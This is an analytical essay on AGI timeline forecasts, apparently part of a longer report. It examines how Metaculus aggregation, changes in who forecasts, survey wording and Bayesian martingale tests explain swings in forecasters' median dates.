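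Part of the new forecast comes from rerunning the old model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI already gave a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date in those futures is February 2027. This is a shaky basis, because the model had treated those futures as very unlikely and Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly establish where it had gone wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the broad answer doesn't depend on the filtered model. But several of the inputs come from inside one company, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't check it.

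Other forecasters read the evidence differently. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he made only minor changes after METR's findings because he had already made the major ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower growth than such forecasts assume.

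All these forecasts also leave out deliberate delay. The August forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial slowdown. A planner who thinks a pause is likely should expect later dates than the AI Futures Project gives.

### FutureSearch's comparison of repeat forecasters

The AI Futures Project is one small group, and its members influence each other. FutureSearch looked for the same pattern among a wider set of forecasters. Its chart includes those who have published at least two precise forecasts with some range of uncertainty. The forecasts had to be for roughly the same milestone, AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Thirteen individuals qualified, including Ajeya Cotra, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The chart also shows the Metaculus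 community and FutureSearch itself.

Most expert surveys and individual forecasters moved towards earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. The direction changed during 2025. FutureSearch names the Metaculus community, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford as moving later, and only Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours review, as moving earlier. In early 2026, all the revisions were towards earlier dates.

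FutureSearch rounded every forecast to one of four dates: about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. The chart is good enough to show the overall trend but not the order in which people changed direction, since a "late 2025" forecast may date from January 2026. The rounding also hides fast changes, such as the fall in the strong question's forecast in the first two months of 2025.

The inclusion rule limits the sample to people who publish repeated, precise forecasts about AGI. These people follow the subject closely, and FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI don't publish such forecasts. FutureSearch also counted some forecasts of narrower milestones as similar enough to include. A count of revisions leaves out anyone who looked at the evidence of early 2026 and saw no reason to change. The finding is good evidence that few of these forecasters moved their dates later during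 those months, but it doesn't establish how many changed their forecasts at all.

### Which sources moved most, and which lagged

The table compares the larger movements as proportions of the years remaining, since the dates refer to different milestones.

| Source | Period | Years remaining | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI | summer 2022 to October 2023 | 37 → 24 | divided by 1.5 |
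| Metaculus, strong question | spring 2022 to spring 2023 | 35 → 8.5 | divided by 4.1 |
| AI researchers, HLMI | October 2023 to December 2024 | 24 → 18 | divided by 1.3 |
| Metaculus, strong question | spring 2023 to December 2024 | 8.5 → 7.0 | divided by 1.2 |
| Metaculus, strong question | January to October 2026 | 7.8 → 4.0 | divided by 1.9 |
| Lifland, automated coder | January to August 2026 | 6.1 → 3.4 | divided by 1.8 |
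| Kokotajlo, automated coder | January to August 2026 | 3.9 → 1.2 | divided by about 3 |

Metaculus moved most in 2022 and 2023, and Kokotajlo moved most in 2026. AI researchers probably lagged behind Metaculus. In mid-2022 their median date was close to the median on Metaculus's strong question, but by mid-2023 it was much later. By December 2024 the researchers' median had become five years earlier, while the strong question's had become about three months later over a similar period. This would fit with researchers still absorbing news that Metaculus forecasters had already acted on, although they may also have been reacting to later events. The superforecasters of 2022 also look slow, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters have underestimated recent progress more than AI experts have.

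Metaculus and the individual forecasters agreed on direction over periods of about a year, but not always over a few months. Between 20 March and 20 June 2026, the strong median moved about six months later, while Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. Metaculus forecasters made their own large move between June and late October, before METR published its report, so the report didn't cause it.

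Forecasters aren't very independent of each other, even if their methods differ. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift towards earlier dates is stronger evidence because independent forecasting methods all show it. Teams in the 2022 tournament listed other people's shortened forecasts among their reasons for expecting AI sooner. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time in August partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt. In April the AI Futures Project counted the confidence of some AI company researchers as weak evidence in itself. An organisation therefore learns more when five such forecasters move together than when one does, but much less than five times as much.

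The differences between sources are also larger than most of the swings within them. Suppose the example group started 2026 on the long plan and applied its band of five to nine years to each source. With the AI Impacts survey or LEAP, it would have stayed on the long plan all year, since both medians were more than fifteen years away. With Kokotajlo's forecast it would have switched in January, with Lifland's in April, and with the strong question in October. Some of that spread exists because the sources forecast different milestones, and an automated coder should arrive before AI that can do every task. A group that follows a forecast of automated coding therefore needs lower trigger points than one that follows a forecast of AGI.

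## How much movement comes from who answers and what is asked?

An aggregate forecast can move by years without anyone changing their mind, because forecasters join and leave. This could account for much of every recent swing in Metaculus's strong question, but probably not all of it, since forecasters who can be tracked individually moved in the same directions. In surveys, wording matters more. Two descriptions of full automation produced medians more than a century apart in the same year, so the survey dates are hard to take literally. But the wording stayed the same from one survey to the next, so it can't explain why the dates moved.

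### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. On a date question, each forecast is a probability distribution, and Metaculus takes their weighted average. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability in that average reaches 50%.

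Suppose Ana, Boris, Chen, Dana and Emil forecast in that order, and each is certain of a single year. Farah and Goran then join, both expecting AGI sooner than any of the first five. Later, Emil re-enters his old forecast, which Metaculus calls reaffirming.

| Forecaster | Year | Weight with five people | After two join | After Emil reaffirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 2030 | – | 21% | 17% |
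| Goran | 2032 | – | 26% | 21% |
| Ana | 2034 | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Chen | 2038 | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| Dana | 2040 | 25% | 13% | 13% |
| Boris | 2045 | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| Emil | 2050 | 32% | 17% | 26% |
| **Median** | | **2040** | **2034** | **2038** |

The median date becomes six years earlier when Farah and Goran join, and then four years later when Emil repeats his existing forecast. With equal weights, the newcomers would have moved it by only two years and Emil would not have moved it at all. Departures can also move a forecast. In an example from Metaculus's own guide, a community forecast falls from 70% to 50% because one person joins and another withdraws.

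The recency weights are useful because a forecast from last week can reflect evidence that wasn't available in 2021. But the formula treats a newcomer, a person with new evidence and a person repeating an old view the same way.

### How much weight newcomers could have had

A large crowd doesn't remove this problem, because the weights fall so steeply as forecasts age. With 1,900 forecasts, the newest 60 carry half the total weight and the oldest 950 carry less than 0.001%.

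The number of forecasters on each stored page shows roughly how many people joined during a swing. The formula then gives the largest share of the weight these newcomers could have held at the end of the swing, assuming none of the earlier forecasters updated.

| Swing | Change in median | Newcomers | Largest possible share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, month to 12 April 2022 | about 6 years earlier | 70 | 87% |
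| Strong, December 2024 to February 2025 | 21 months earlier | 62 | 56% |
| Strong, February to October 2025 | 3.2 years later | at least 250 | over 95% |
| Strong, June to October 2026 | 27 months earlier | fewer than 100 | about 70% |

Of these movements, the rise during 2025 could owe the most to a change in who was forecasting. At the extreme, the February and October medians could describe two almost entirely different groups of people. If 250 earlier forecasters also updated in those months, at the same pace as 250 newcomers joined, the newcomers' share would be about half, still enough to move a median a long way. Metaculus rounds its count of forecasters to the nearest hundred, so we can't tell exactly how many people joined during the 2026 decline.

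These shares are upper limits, and some earlier forecasters certainly did update. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's magazine essay on AI forecasting, quotes several who explained why they changed their dates in spring 2022. Google had just described PaLM, a language model trained with much more computing power than its predecessors, and its results suggested that larger models would keep improving. So the drop that April came from both newcomers and people who had changed their minds, and the public data don't show the proportions.

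### Forecasts that nobody has updated

Aggregates can also move too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, was among those who revised their forecasts in spring 2022, and Alexander quotes him as saying he hadn't touched his forecast on the question for two years. Kokotajlo said he had mostly just rethought the problem, and that big news often prompts people to do this. An aggregate may therefore jump in the month of a famous release because people return to the site with conclusions they could have reached a year earlier.

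Copying can slow an aggregate further. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that people can score well by entering the community's forecast on every question. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If two people give 20% and 80% to an event that then happens, they score 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34. Someone who copies their average forecast of 50% does better, scoring 0.25. One of the paper's authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought a newcomer who only copied could reach the top 100 within a few months.

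A copier adds no information but, as the newest forecaster, takes weight from people who have looked at the evidence. According to the paper, people who copy on many questions also tend to update rarely. Metaculus has since retired the points system it used then, but it still scores forecasters against one another, so it probably still rewards copying.

Old forecasts lose weight only when other people forecast after them, so lag is worse on a question that gets few new forecasts. About 140 people joined the weak question between July 2025 and October 2026. If none of the earlier forecasters updated, forecasts from before July 2025 still held between a tenth and a third of the weight in October 2026. They could have supplied a good part of the 27% probability then on dates that had already passed.

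Metaculus automatically withdraws old forecasts, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. But Anthony set the weak question to run from January 2020 to January 2200, and 10% of that is 18 years. Unless Metaculus caps the period or forecasters choose a shorter one, it won't withdraw any forecasts from the question before 2038.

Some evidence suggests that Metaculus as a whole does not lag seriously. If an aggregate absorbed news slowly, one move would usually be followed by another in the same direction. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked for this pattern and found slight momentum from one day to the next on questions with many forecasters, and none over two days. The analyst had little confidence that the result held for any particular question. The test also covered delays of days, whereas Kokotajlo's delay was two years.

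### What the weak and strong questions require

Both questions require a single system to pass several tests, but the tests differ. For the weak question, the system must pass a Turing test at the level of the silver Loebner Prize, which was awarded in a chatbot contest that has since been discontinued. It must also interpret ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s.

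Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces the strong question's criteria:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose it as a machine.
- With suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent.
- It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and averages at least 90%.
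- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt.

The system must also be integrated enough to explain its answers or report on its progress with the model car, so a developer can't just bundle four specialised programs together.

Because a system has to pass every test, the hardest one largely determines the date. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three tests a 90% chance of being passed by 2030, gives the robot test a 40% chance, and treats the four as independent. The chance that a system passes all of them by 2030 is 0.9³ × 0.4, or 29%. If software improves so much that the first three become certain, the chance rises only to 40%. If the forecaster instead sees an impressive robot and doubles the robot test's chance to 80%, the overall chance rises to 58%, even though the forecaster expects nothing different from software. The tests aren't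 actually independent, but a single hard one still has the most influence on the forecast.

The game and the discontinued prize create a different problem, because a system may be able to pass a test that nobody bothers to run. One top-100 Metaculus forecaster, quoted by Alexander, worried more about whether anyone would put an AI through all the tests than about whether an AI could pass them. The strong question partly addresses this, since it can also resolve on a credible statement from a developer or on the vote of a three-person committee.

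When a resolution source such as a prize disappears, Metaculus's administrators try to find an equivalent, and they may cancel the question if there isn't one. Forecasters on the weak question therefore have to predict what the administrators will accept. If forecasters come to expect a strict reading, the median forecast moves later, even if their view of how fast AI is advancing hasn't changed.

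The median forecasts for the two questions moved in opposite directions between 30 October 2025 and 20 June 2026. The weak median moved eight months later, from October 2027 to June 2028, while the strong median moved about four months earlier, from June 2033 to February 2033. An organisation that followed only one of these questions would have concluded that AGI was getting closer or further away depending on which one it followed.

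The passage of time alone could have produced the weak question's move. At the end of August 2025, its forecasters had placed a quarter of their probability before January 2026. Removing all the dates that had passed by 20 June 2026, and rescaling the rest, would have moved that forecast's median to about mid-2029. Much less of the strong question's probability was on dates that had passed, because its lower quartile was in October 2028. Different people also forecast on the two questions. The clauses may have mattered too, with robots improving while the game and the prize remained unresolved. Separate forecasts for each clause would show how much the clauses contributed.

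The clauses matter much less for the large swings before 2023. Alexander notes the two questions had moved more or less together until then, which suggests forecasters were revising their views of AI in general. A dispute over an Atari game can plausibly move a date by months, but it poorly explains a 26-year fall on a question that doesn't include the game.

### How wording changes survey answers

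The AI Impacts surveys describe full automation in two ways. The HLMI question is about every task, while another question, which follows a list of particular jobs, is about every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. But Alexander reports that the medians in 2016 were 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations.

The gap between the forecasts for every task and every occupation grew to over a century in 2022 and was still 69 years in 2023. In both surveys, researchers expected to wait nearly four times as long for every occupation as for every task. An organisation could use either series to track proportional changes, but the dates themselves would lead to very different plans.

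Sarma and colleagues say the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would justify a later date. But the wording Alexander quotes is about when such machines "could be built", which doesn't require deployment. A more likely reason for the later date is that respondents had just been thinking about individual jobs and had some difficult ones in mind. Alexander suspects many of them had never considered the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot.

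Researchers also give different forecasts depending on whether the survey sets a probability and asks for the year, or sets a year and asks for the probability. In 2016, when asked what year AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do one image-classification task, the median answer was 2020. When asked for the probability by 2026, the answer was also 50%. Consistent respondents would have given a higher probability for the later year. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of this framing at 10 to 15 years for a single definition of advanced AI, about as large as the whole fall in the HLMI median between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

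People with good forecasting records also give different answers when a question is asked differently. After the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070. In the same questionnaire, about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Hadshar calls these views inconsistent, and the two extra years can hardly explain the difference.

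A survey's forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of machine learning researchers, did this in two ways. One method averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The other fitted a curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and took the median of each of the curve's parameters. The second method gave a steeper combined forecast, with the probability concentrated in fewer years, partly because a gamma distribution assumes that the milestone will eventually arrive. A planner comparing two surveys should therefore check that the analysts combined the answers in the same way.

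### Whether successive surveys reached the same people

According to Alexander, only 45 of the 740 people who answered the 2022 AI Impacts survey had also answered in 2016. The 2023 survey added more venues, which changed the mix of respondents further.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys are the better comparison because both the wording and the type of respondent stayed the same. The HLMI median moved by only two years. Alexander found that the typical date for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, moved three years later over the six years. This is about halfway between respondents keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. He suspects that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year they are asked. If so, part of the movement in a survey median comes only from the passage of time.

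### Which faults can be corrected

When surveys repeat the same wording, framing can still affect the level of the answers, but it doesn't explain changes between surveys. AI Impacts has largely kept its wording the same, so the two most recent falls in its HLMI median are not framing effects. The size of those falls is still uncertain because the respondents changed between surveys.

Following the same people removes the composition effect. FutureSearch's chart tracks repeat forecasters, and most of their revisions went in the same direction as Metaculus's. During 2026, the years remaining until Lifland's median for an automated coder also shrank by almost the same factor as the strong question's. So a swing of that size can happen without newcomers, at least for one forecaster who follows the subject closely. However, the chart doesn't hold the question wording constant.

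Asking a fixed panel the same question repeatedly would show how much forecasts move when neither the respondents nor the question changes. The 2022 tournament came close to this for four months. Hadshar reports that the spread of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI narrowed by 38% in that time, while the spread among AI specialists widened by 35%, although there were only nine of them. The tournament ended before ChatGPT's release and the reversals of 2025 and 2026, so it can't show how a stable group would have reacted to them. Panels also have drawbacks, since members drop out and those who remain may defend their earlier answers.

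Metaculus holds every individual forecast, so it could correct its series without recruiting anyone by calculating a second median from only the people who forecast at both the start and the end of a swing. It could reduce lag just as easily by leaving out forecasts more than, say, six months old. A problematic clause in a question is harder to fix, because rewriting an open question is unfair to people who have already forecast on it and makes earlier and later forecasts hard to compare. Running a new question without the clause alongside the old one avoids both problems, but the new question would have no earlier forecasts for comparison.

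So far, these corrections support the direction of the 2025 and 2026 swings but not their exact size. The three-year rise in the strong question's median during 2025 is the least certain, because many of the people who contributed to the October median may not have answered in February.

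## How much should a rational forecast move?

A fixed group of forecasters who handled all the evidence perfectly would still change their forecasts, sometimes sharply. Probability theory limits how far their probabilities for a fixed event should move on average, and the swings on Metaculus's strong question since late 2024 are well inside that limit. But the limit is loose enough that a forecast full of noise could also stay within it. Most people quote median dates, which have no comparable limit.

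### Revisions can be large but not predictable

A Bayesian forecaster gives each possibility a probability and revises it according to how well that possibility predicted the new evidence. Suppose she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, and a report on AI progress is due next month. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the report will show very fast progress, which would raise her forecast to 35%. If the report doesn't show this, her forecast has to fall to 3.75%, because the average over both results (0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 3.75%) must equal her current 10%. If the average came to 15%, her forecast should already be 15%.

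A rational probability for a fixed event is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given what is known now, is its present value. This applies to "AGI before 2030" but not to "AGI within five years", because the deadline for the latter moves every day.

Big revisions are therefore fine, as long as nobody could have predicted their direction. Whether past revisions of AGI forecasts predict later ones is an empirical question. But big revisions can't happen too often. A rational probability that starts at p will reach q or higher at most p/q of the time. If a 10% forecast reached 45% more than about 22% of the time, the average later forecast would exceed 10% even if it fell to zero in every other case.

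This bound is enough to judge the largest swing on the strong question. The median was mid-2057 in spring 2022 and October 2031 a year later, so the forecast chance of arrival by October 2031 rose to 50%. If that chance was 15% in 2022, a rational forecast would make such a move at most 30% of the time. The bound falls below 5% only if the starting chance was below 2.5%, which seems too low for forecasters this uncertain. So even a 26-year fall doesn't prove that the forecasters were irrational. The fall also attracts attention because it was so large, and among many forecasts a few will make unlikely moves.

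### Movement and uncertainty

The p/q bound depends only on the highest point a forecast reaches. A forecast that went from 40% to 60% and back every month would never break it, though something would clearly be wrong. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test that uses the whole path. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is zero at 0% and 100% and peaks at 0.25 when the forecast is 50%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

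The proof is short. Let p be today's probability and p′ the next one. Add the squared change to the uncertainty that will remain after it:

(p′ − p)² + p′(1 − p′) = p′ − 2pp′ + p²

The forecaster knows p and expects p′ to equal p on average. The expected value of the right-hand side is therefore p − 2p² + p², or p(1 − p), which is her present uncertainty. So the expected squared change at the next revision equals the amount by which she expects her uncertainty to fall. The same argument applies to every later revision and to any kind of evidence, so the result holds over any number of revisions. Once the event is settled, no uncertainty is left, so total movement must on average equal the initial uncertainty.

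Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. An observer gives two heads a 25% chance, so initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, her forecast drops to zero and stays there, so movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, her forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

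How much a rational forecast should move depends on how uncertain it is at the start. If a forecast starts at 50%, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.25, on average, by the time the question is settled. That is equivalent to 25 revisions of ten percentage points or 100 revisions of five, in any mixture of directions. A forecaster whose total is regularly much higher is changing her mind without learning anything, and if it is regularly much lower, she is becoming certain too easily.

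This budget applies to squared changes and not to the plain distance travelled, because a rational forecast that takes many tiny steps can cover any distance. The strong question's median rose by 3.6 years from February 2025 to January 2026, then fell by 3.0 years by October 2026, for a total of 6.6 years. Counting the smaller reversal in spring 2026 brings the total to more than 7.5 years. Because this total grows with the number of readings, it can't show that the forecast moved too much.

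### A worked example

Take an invented forecast for AGI before 2030 that goes from 10% to 35%, 45%, 30% and finally 38%.

| Probability | Change | Movement so far | Remaining uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 35% | +25 points | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 45% | +10 points | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 30% | −15 points | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 38% | +8 points | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

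The event is still unresolved, so the movement so far isn't enough to judge the forecast. The last column adds the remaining uncertainty, which is the movement a rational forecaster must still expect before 2030. By the proof above, this total is a martingale. It started at 0.09 and has reached 0.337. Since a rational forecaster's total is never negative and averages 0.09, it gets this high at most 0.09/0.337, or 27%, of the time.

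That is suggestive at most, because this path has moved only 0.10. For a forecast that starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin would reject rationality with 95% confidence only if movement exceeded about 1.6.

Nearly all of the excess comes from the initial climb to 45%. The later reversals, down to 30% and then up to 38%, add little, though they look like indecision. If the forecast had begun at 45%, they would have raised the total only from 0.25 to 0.26, which could happen to a rational forecaster up to 94% of the time. The p/q bound, which considers only the climb, sets a lower ceiling than the movement test on how often a rational forecaster would produce such a result, 22% instead of 27%.

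A ceiling calculated over all possible worlds may be too low for any AGI forecast, because we can only see forecast paths from worlds where AGI hasn't arrived. Here the forecaster gave at least a 90% chance that AGI wouldn't have arrived by now, so correcting for this raises the ceiling by at most three percentage points, from 27% to 30%.

### The real forecasts since late 2024

At least for the recent swings, we can replace the invented fixed-date probabilities with estimates from real forecasts. Five dated readings of the strong question include quartiles, and interpolating linearly between the lower quartile and the median gives an approximate probability that AGI arrives before 2030.

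Manifold's play-money traders directly forecast whether AGI will arrive before fixed dates. In April 2025, the page for *Will we get AGI before 2030?* listed a 52% chance of AGI before 2029 and a 34% chance before 2028. The estimate for before 2029 fell to 26% by October 2025 and was 29% in April 2026, according to a later copy of the page for *Will we get AGI before 2029?*. The estimate for before 2028 had fallen to 15% by May 2026 (*Will we get AGI before 2028?*). A much older Metaculus question, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), is about whether a machine will match graduate students in a two-hour examination.

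| Forecast | Readings | Movement | Uncertainty, first and last | Ceiling for a rational forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong question, before 2030 (December 2024 to October 2026) | 39, 48, 32, 30, 42% | 0.05 | 0.24, 0.24 | about 80% |
| Manifold, AGI before 2029 (April 2025 to April 2026) | 52, 26, 29% | 0.07 | 0.25, 0.21 | 91% |
| Manifold, AGI before 2028 (April 2025 to May 2026) | 34, 15% | 0.04 | 0.22, 0.13 | none |
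| Anthony, parity before 2040 (October 2024 to November 2025) | 97.5, 96% | 0.0002 | 0.02, 0.04 | 63% |

None of these paths is unusual for a rational forecaster. The strong question's median moved more than three years later and then three years earlier, but its chance of AGI before 2030 stayed between 30% and 48%. If evidence arrived at a steady rate between December 2024 and January 2030, a rational forecast that began at 39% would have an expected movement of about 0.09 in the first 22 months. The strong question's movement was 0.05. Evidence may not arrive steadily, and the readings miss some changes between them, but there is no sign of excess movement.

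A planner should therefore expect even a perfect forecaster's estimates to swing. At that steady rate, a typical change is about 11 percentage points every three months.

The Manifold price for AGI before 2028 moved less than its uncertainty fell, so the test sets no ceiling on it. Some of that fall was due to time passing without AGI. The market on 2029 has a different weakness. Its three prices don't all refer to quite the same event, because a moderator tied its outcome to another market's in November 2025, between the last two readings.

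The parity question has the lowest ceiling of the four, although it moved by only one and a half points. Small changes near certainty carry a lot of information. A fall from 97.5% to 96%, for example, raises the chance of failure from one in 40 to one in 25. The forecasting question *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* measured changes on the parity question using the odds, p/(1 − p), and counted AI progress as surprisingly sudden if the odds of parity before 2040 at least tripled within two months. How surprising a tripling is depends on the starting point. Odds triple when a forecast rises from 10% to 25%, which a rational forecast does at most 40% of the time. They also triple between 97.5% and 99.2%, but a rational forecast could make that move 98% of the time, so it would be surprising only if it happened within a short period such as two months.

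### Why one AGI question can't fail the test

Noise alone might also produce the strong question's movement of 0.05. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected movement at each revision. If the true probability hadn't changed since December 2024, and each of the five readings missed it by about eight points in a random direction, expected movement would be 0.05. Newcomers could have held more than half the weight in several of these readings, so errors of that size are quite possible. The test can detect excessive movement, but it can't distinguish noise from evidence when the total isn't excessive.

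A single forecast path would have to move an extraordinary amount to fail the 95% test. If the forecast starts at 50%, it fails the simplest version of the test only if its movement exceeds 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cut-off to 2.69 by bounding the variance, and their numerical work suggests the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. At its recent pace, the strong question's forecast for 2030 would accumulate about 0.13 of movement before the deadline.

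Too little movement is even harder to prove, because evidence sometimes comes only in rare, decisive events. The price in Manifold's market *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* was 74% in April 2025 and still 74% in Manifold's May 2026 snapshot. The market had 32 traders both times, so the most likely explanation is that nobody was paying attention, but the movement test can't rule out that the traders were all rational.

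The test becomes powerful when it combines many questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using its standard statistical version only when total movement is at least 3, which takes roughly a dozen settled questions that each started at 50%. Because AGI will arrive only once, the forecasts in the table above all depend on the same outcome, and their combined movement is about 0.16, far below that threshold.

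Another difficulty is that these forecasts are aggregates, while the martingale rule applies to one person's beliefs. Suppose three people give AGI chances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the middle one is about to read a report. It has a 20% chance of raising her forecast to 50% and an 80% chance of lowering it to zero, so her expected forecast stays at 10%. The group's median, however, will become either 20% or 5%, for an expected value of 8%. The median is therefore expected to fall even though she is rational. The average of the three forecasts has no expected change in this example, but it too can move if people join or leave the group.

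Using the median instead of the mean can change the result a lot. On the parity question in October 2024, the median in Anthony's stored page was 97.5% and the mean was 83.2%, so the budget for future movement was about 0.02 using the median and 0.14 using the mean.

### What the test has found in other fields

Large collections of settled forecasts show how much excess movement is normal. Augenblick and Rabin tested three of them by dividing the average movement by the average reduction in uncertainty. Rational updating would produce a ratio of 1.

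| Forecasts | Number of events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers on geopolitical events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm for the chance of winning a baseball game | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting market, during sports matches | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The 3,408 volunteers are the closest comparison for AGI forecasters. Their probabilities moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. Imprecise reporting is unlikely to explain the excess, because volunteers whose true belief was 50% would typically have had to misreport it by about 13 points. The excess was also a stable trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

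The betting market did better than the volunteers. Its ratio fell to 1.01 once Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades, which suggests that combining many people's judgements with money at stake removes most of the excess. But prices in larger markets can still move too much. Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, adapted the test to options on the S&P 500, a share index. Option prices also depend on how much investors dislike risk, so they calculated how much movement each level of risk aversion could explain. In many cases, no level could explain all the movement. The excess was larger when other measures indicated that investors were overreacting to news, and it had no detectable relation to changes in the price of risk.

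As a rough starting point, if AGI forecasters resemble the volunteers, about a sixth of their squared movement is excess and the rest is the normal result of learning new information. The excess could be larger for AGI forecasters, because the volunteers forecast events that soon settled and could learn from their mistakes, while no AGI forecast has yet been settled by AGI arriving.

A ratio near 1 wouldn't prove that forecasters had updated well, either, because some mistakes increase movement and others reduce it. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, forecasters who discounted their previous beliefs by 5% at each step had a ratio of 1.14, and those who discounted them by 25% had a ratio of 2.44. Those who gave each new signal 15% too little weight had a ratio of 0.84. A platform where some forecasters overreact to news and others rarely update could still have a ratio of about 1.

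### Why median dates follow different rules

Everything above is about the probability of a fixed event. A median date can move in a predictable direction even when the probability of AGI arriving by any given date is a martingale.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2060. Her median is 2030. Next month's evidence will change the chance of 2030 to either 75% or 45%, with equal probability, so she still expects it to be 60% on average. But her median will stay at 2030 in the first case and jump to 2060 in the second. Her expected median for next month is therefore 2045, fifteen years later than today's, and she knows this in advance even though she has made no mistake.

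The average date is more constrained, because a rational forecaster's average is a martingale, meaning that its expected change is always zero. But there is no fixed limit on how much it can move. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of averages is likely under some pattern of evidence, as long as extreme outcomes are possible. For example, the average date can move two years closer every spring if each spring there was also a small chance that it would move several decades further away.

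How much a forecast should move depends on how uncertain it is. If a forecast is rational, the expected sum of squared changes in its average date equals the expected reduction in its variance. Suppose an AGI forecast has a standard deviation of ten years, which isn't much for a distribution with a long right tail. Its variance is 100, so the squared changes in its average date should, on average, add up to 100 by the time AGI arrives. Four moves of five years would produce that total, as would 25 moves of two years. The strong question's forecast recently moved 3.6 years later and 3.0 years earlier, and the squares of those moves add up to 22. Those are moves in a median, so the comparison is loose, but people with forecasts this broad should expect their dates to shift by years.

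A large shift can still be unreasonable. In December 2025, Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a demanding Turing test, had an average date of 2032. By May 2026, the average was 2046 in Manifold's later copy of the market. Over roughly the same period, the price for AGI before 2029 on the same site rose by three points, and Metaculus's strong median moved earlier. A difference in definitions can't easily explain a fourteen-year shift, so at least one of the two average dates probably didn't reflect what most traders believed.

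### Forecasts that stay the same distance away

People often complain that AGI forecasters always say AGI is the same number of years away. A rational forecaster can do this if they think AGI has the same chance of arriving each year. Suppose that chance is 28%, which makes the median wait 2.1 years. If AGI doesn't arrive, the forecast changes as follows.

| Start of | Chance of AGI before 2030 | Years remaining | Median date |
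|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 81% | 2.1 | early 2027 |
| 2026 | 73% | 2.1 | early 2028 |
| 2027 | 63% | 2.1 | early 2029 |
| 2028 | 48% | 2.1 | early 2030 |
| 2029 | 28% | 2.1 | early 2031 |

The years remaining never shrink, so the median date moves a year later every year. The chance of arrival before 2030 falls steadily only if AGI doesn't arrive, so the forecaster could not have predicted the fall in advance, and it isn't a mistake. Each year the forecaster also gave a 28% chance to AGI arriving, which would have sent the forecast to 100%. At the start of 2025, for instance, the expected forecast a year later was 0.28 × 100% + 0.72 × 73%, or 81%.

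Metaculus's weak question has behaved much like this. The median was a little over two years away in March 2023 and about two years away in June 2026. With a median wait of 2.1 years, the chance that no qualifying system has arrived halves every 2.1 years, so it falls to 34% over the three and a quarter years between those readings. A forecaster who assumed a constant chance of arrival throughout would have given this outcome a probability of about one in three, so it is not strong evidence against that assumption.

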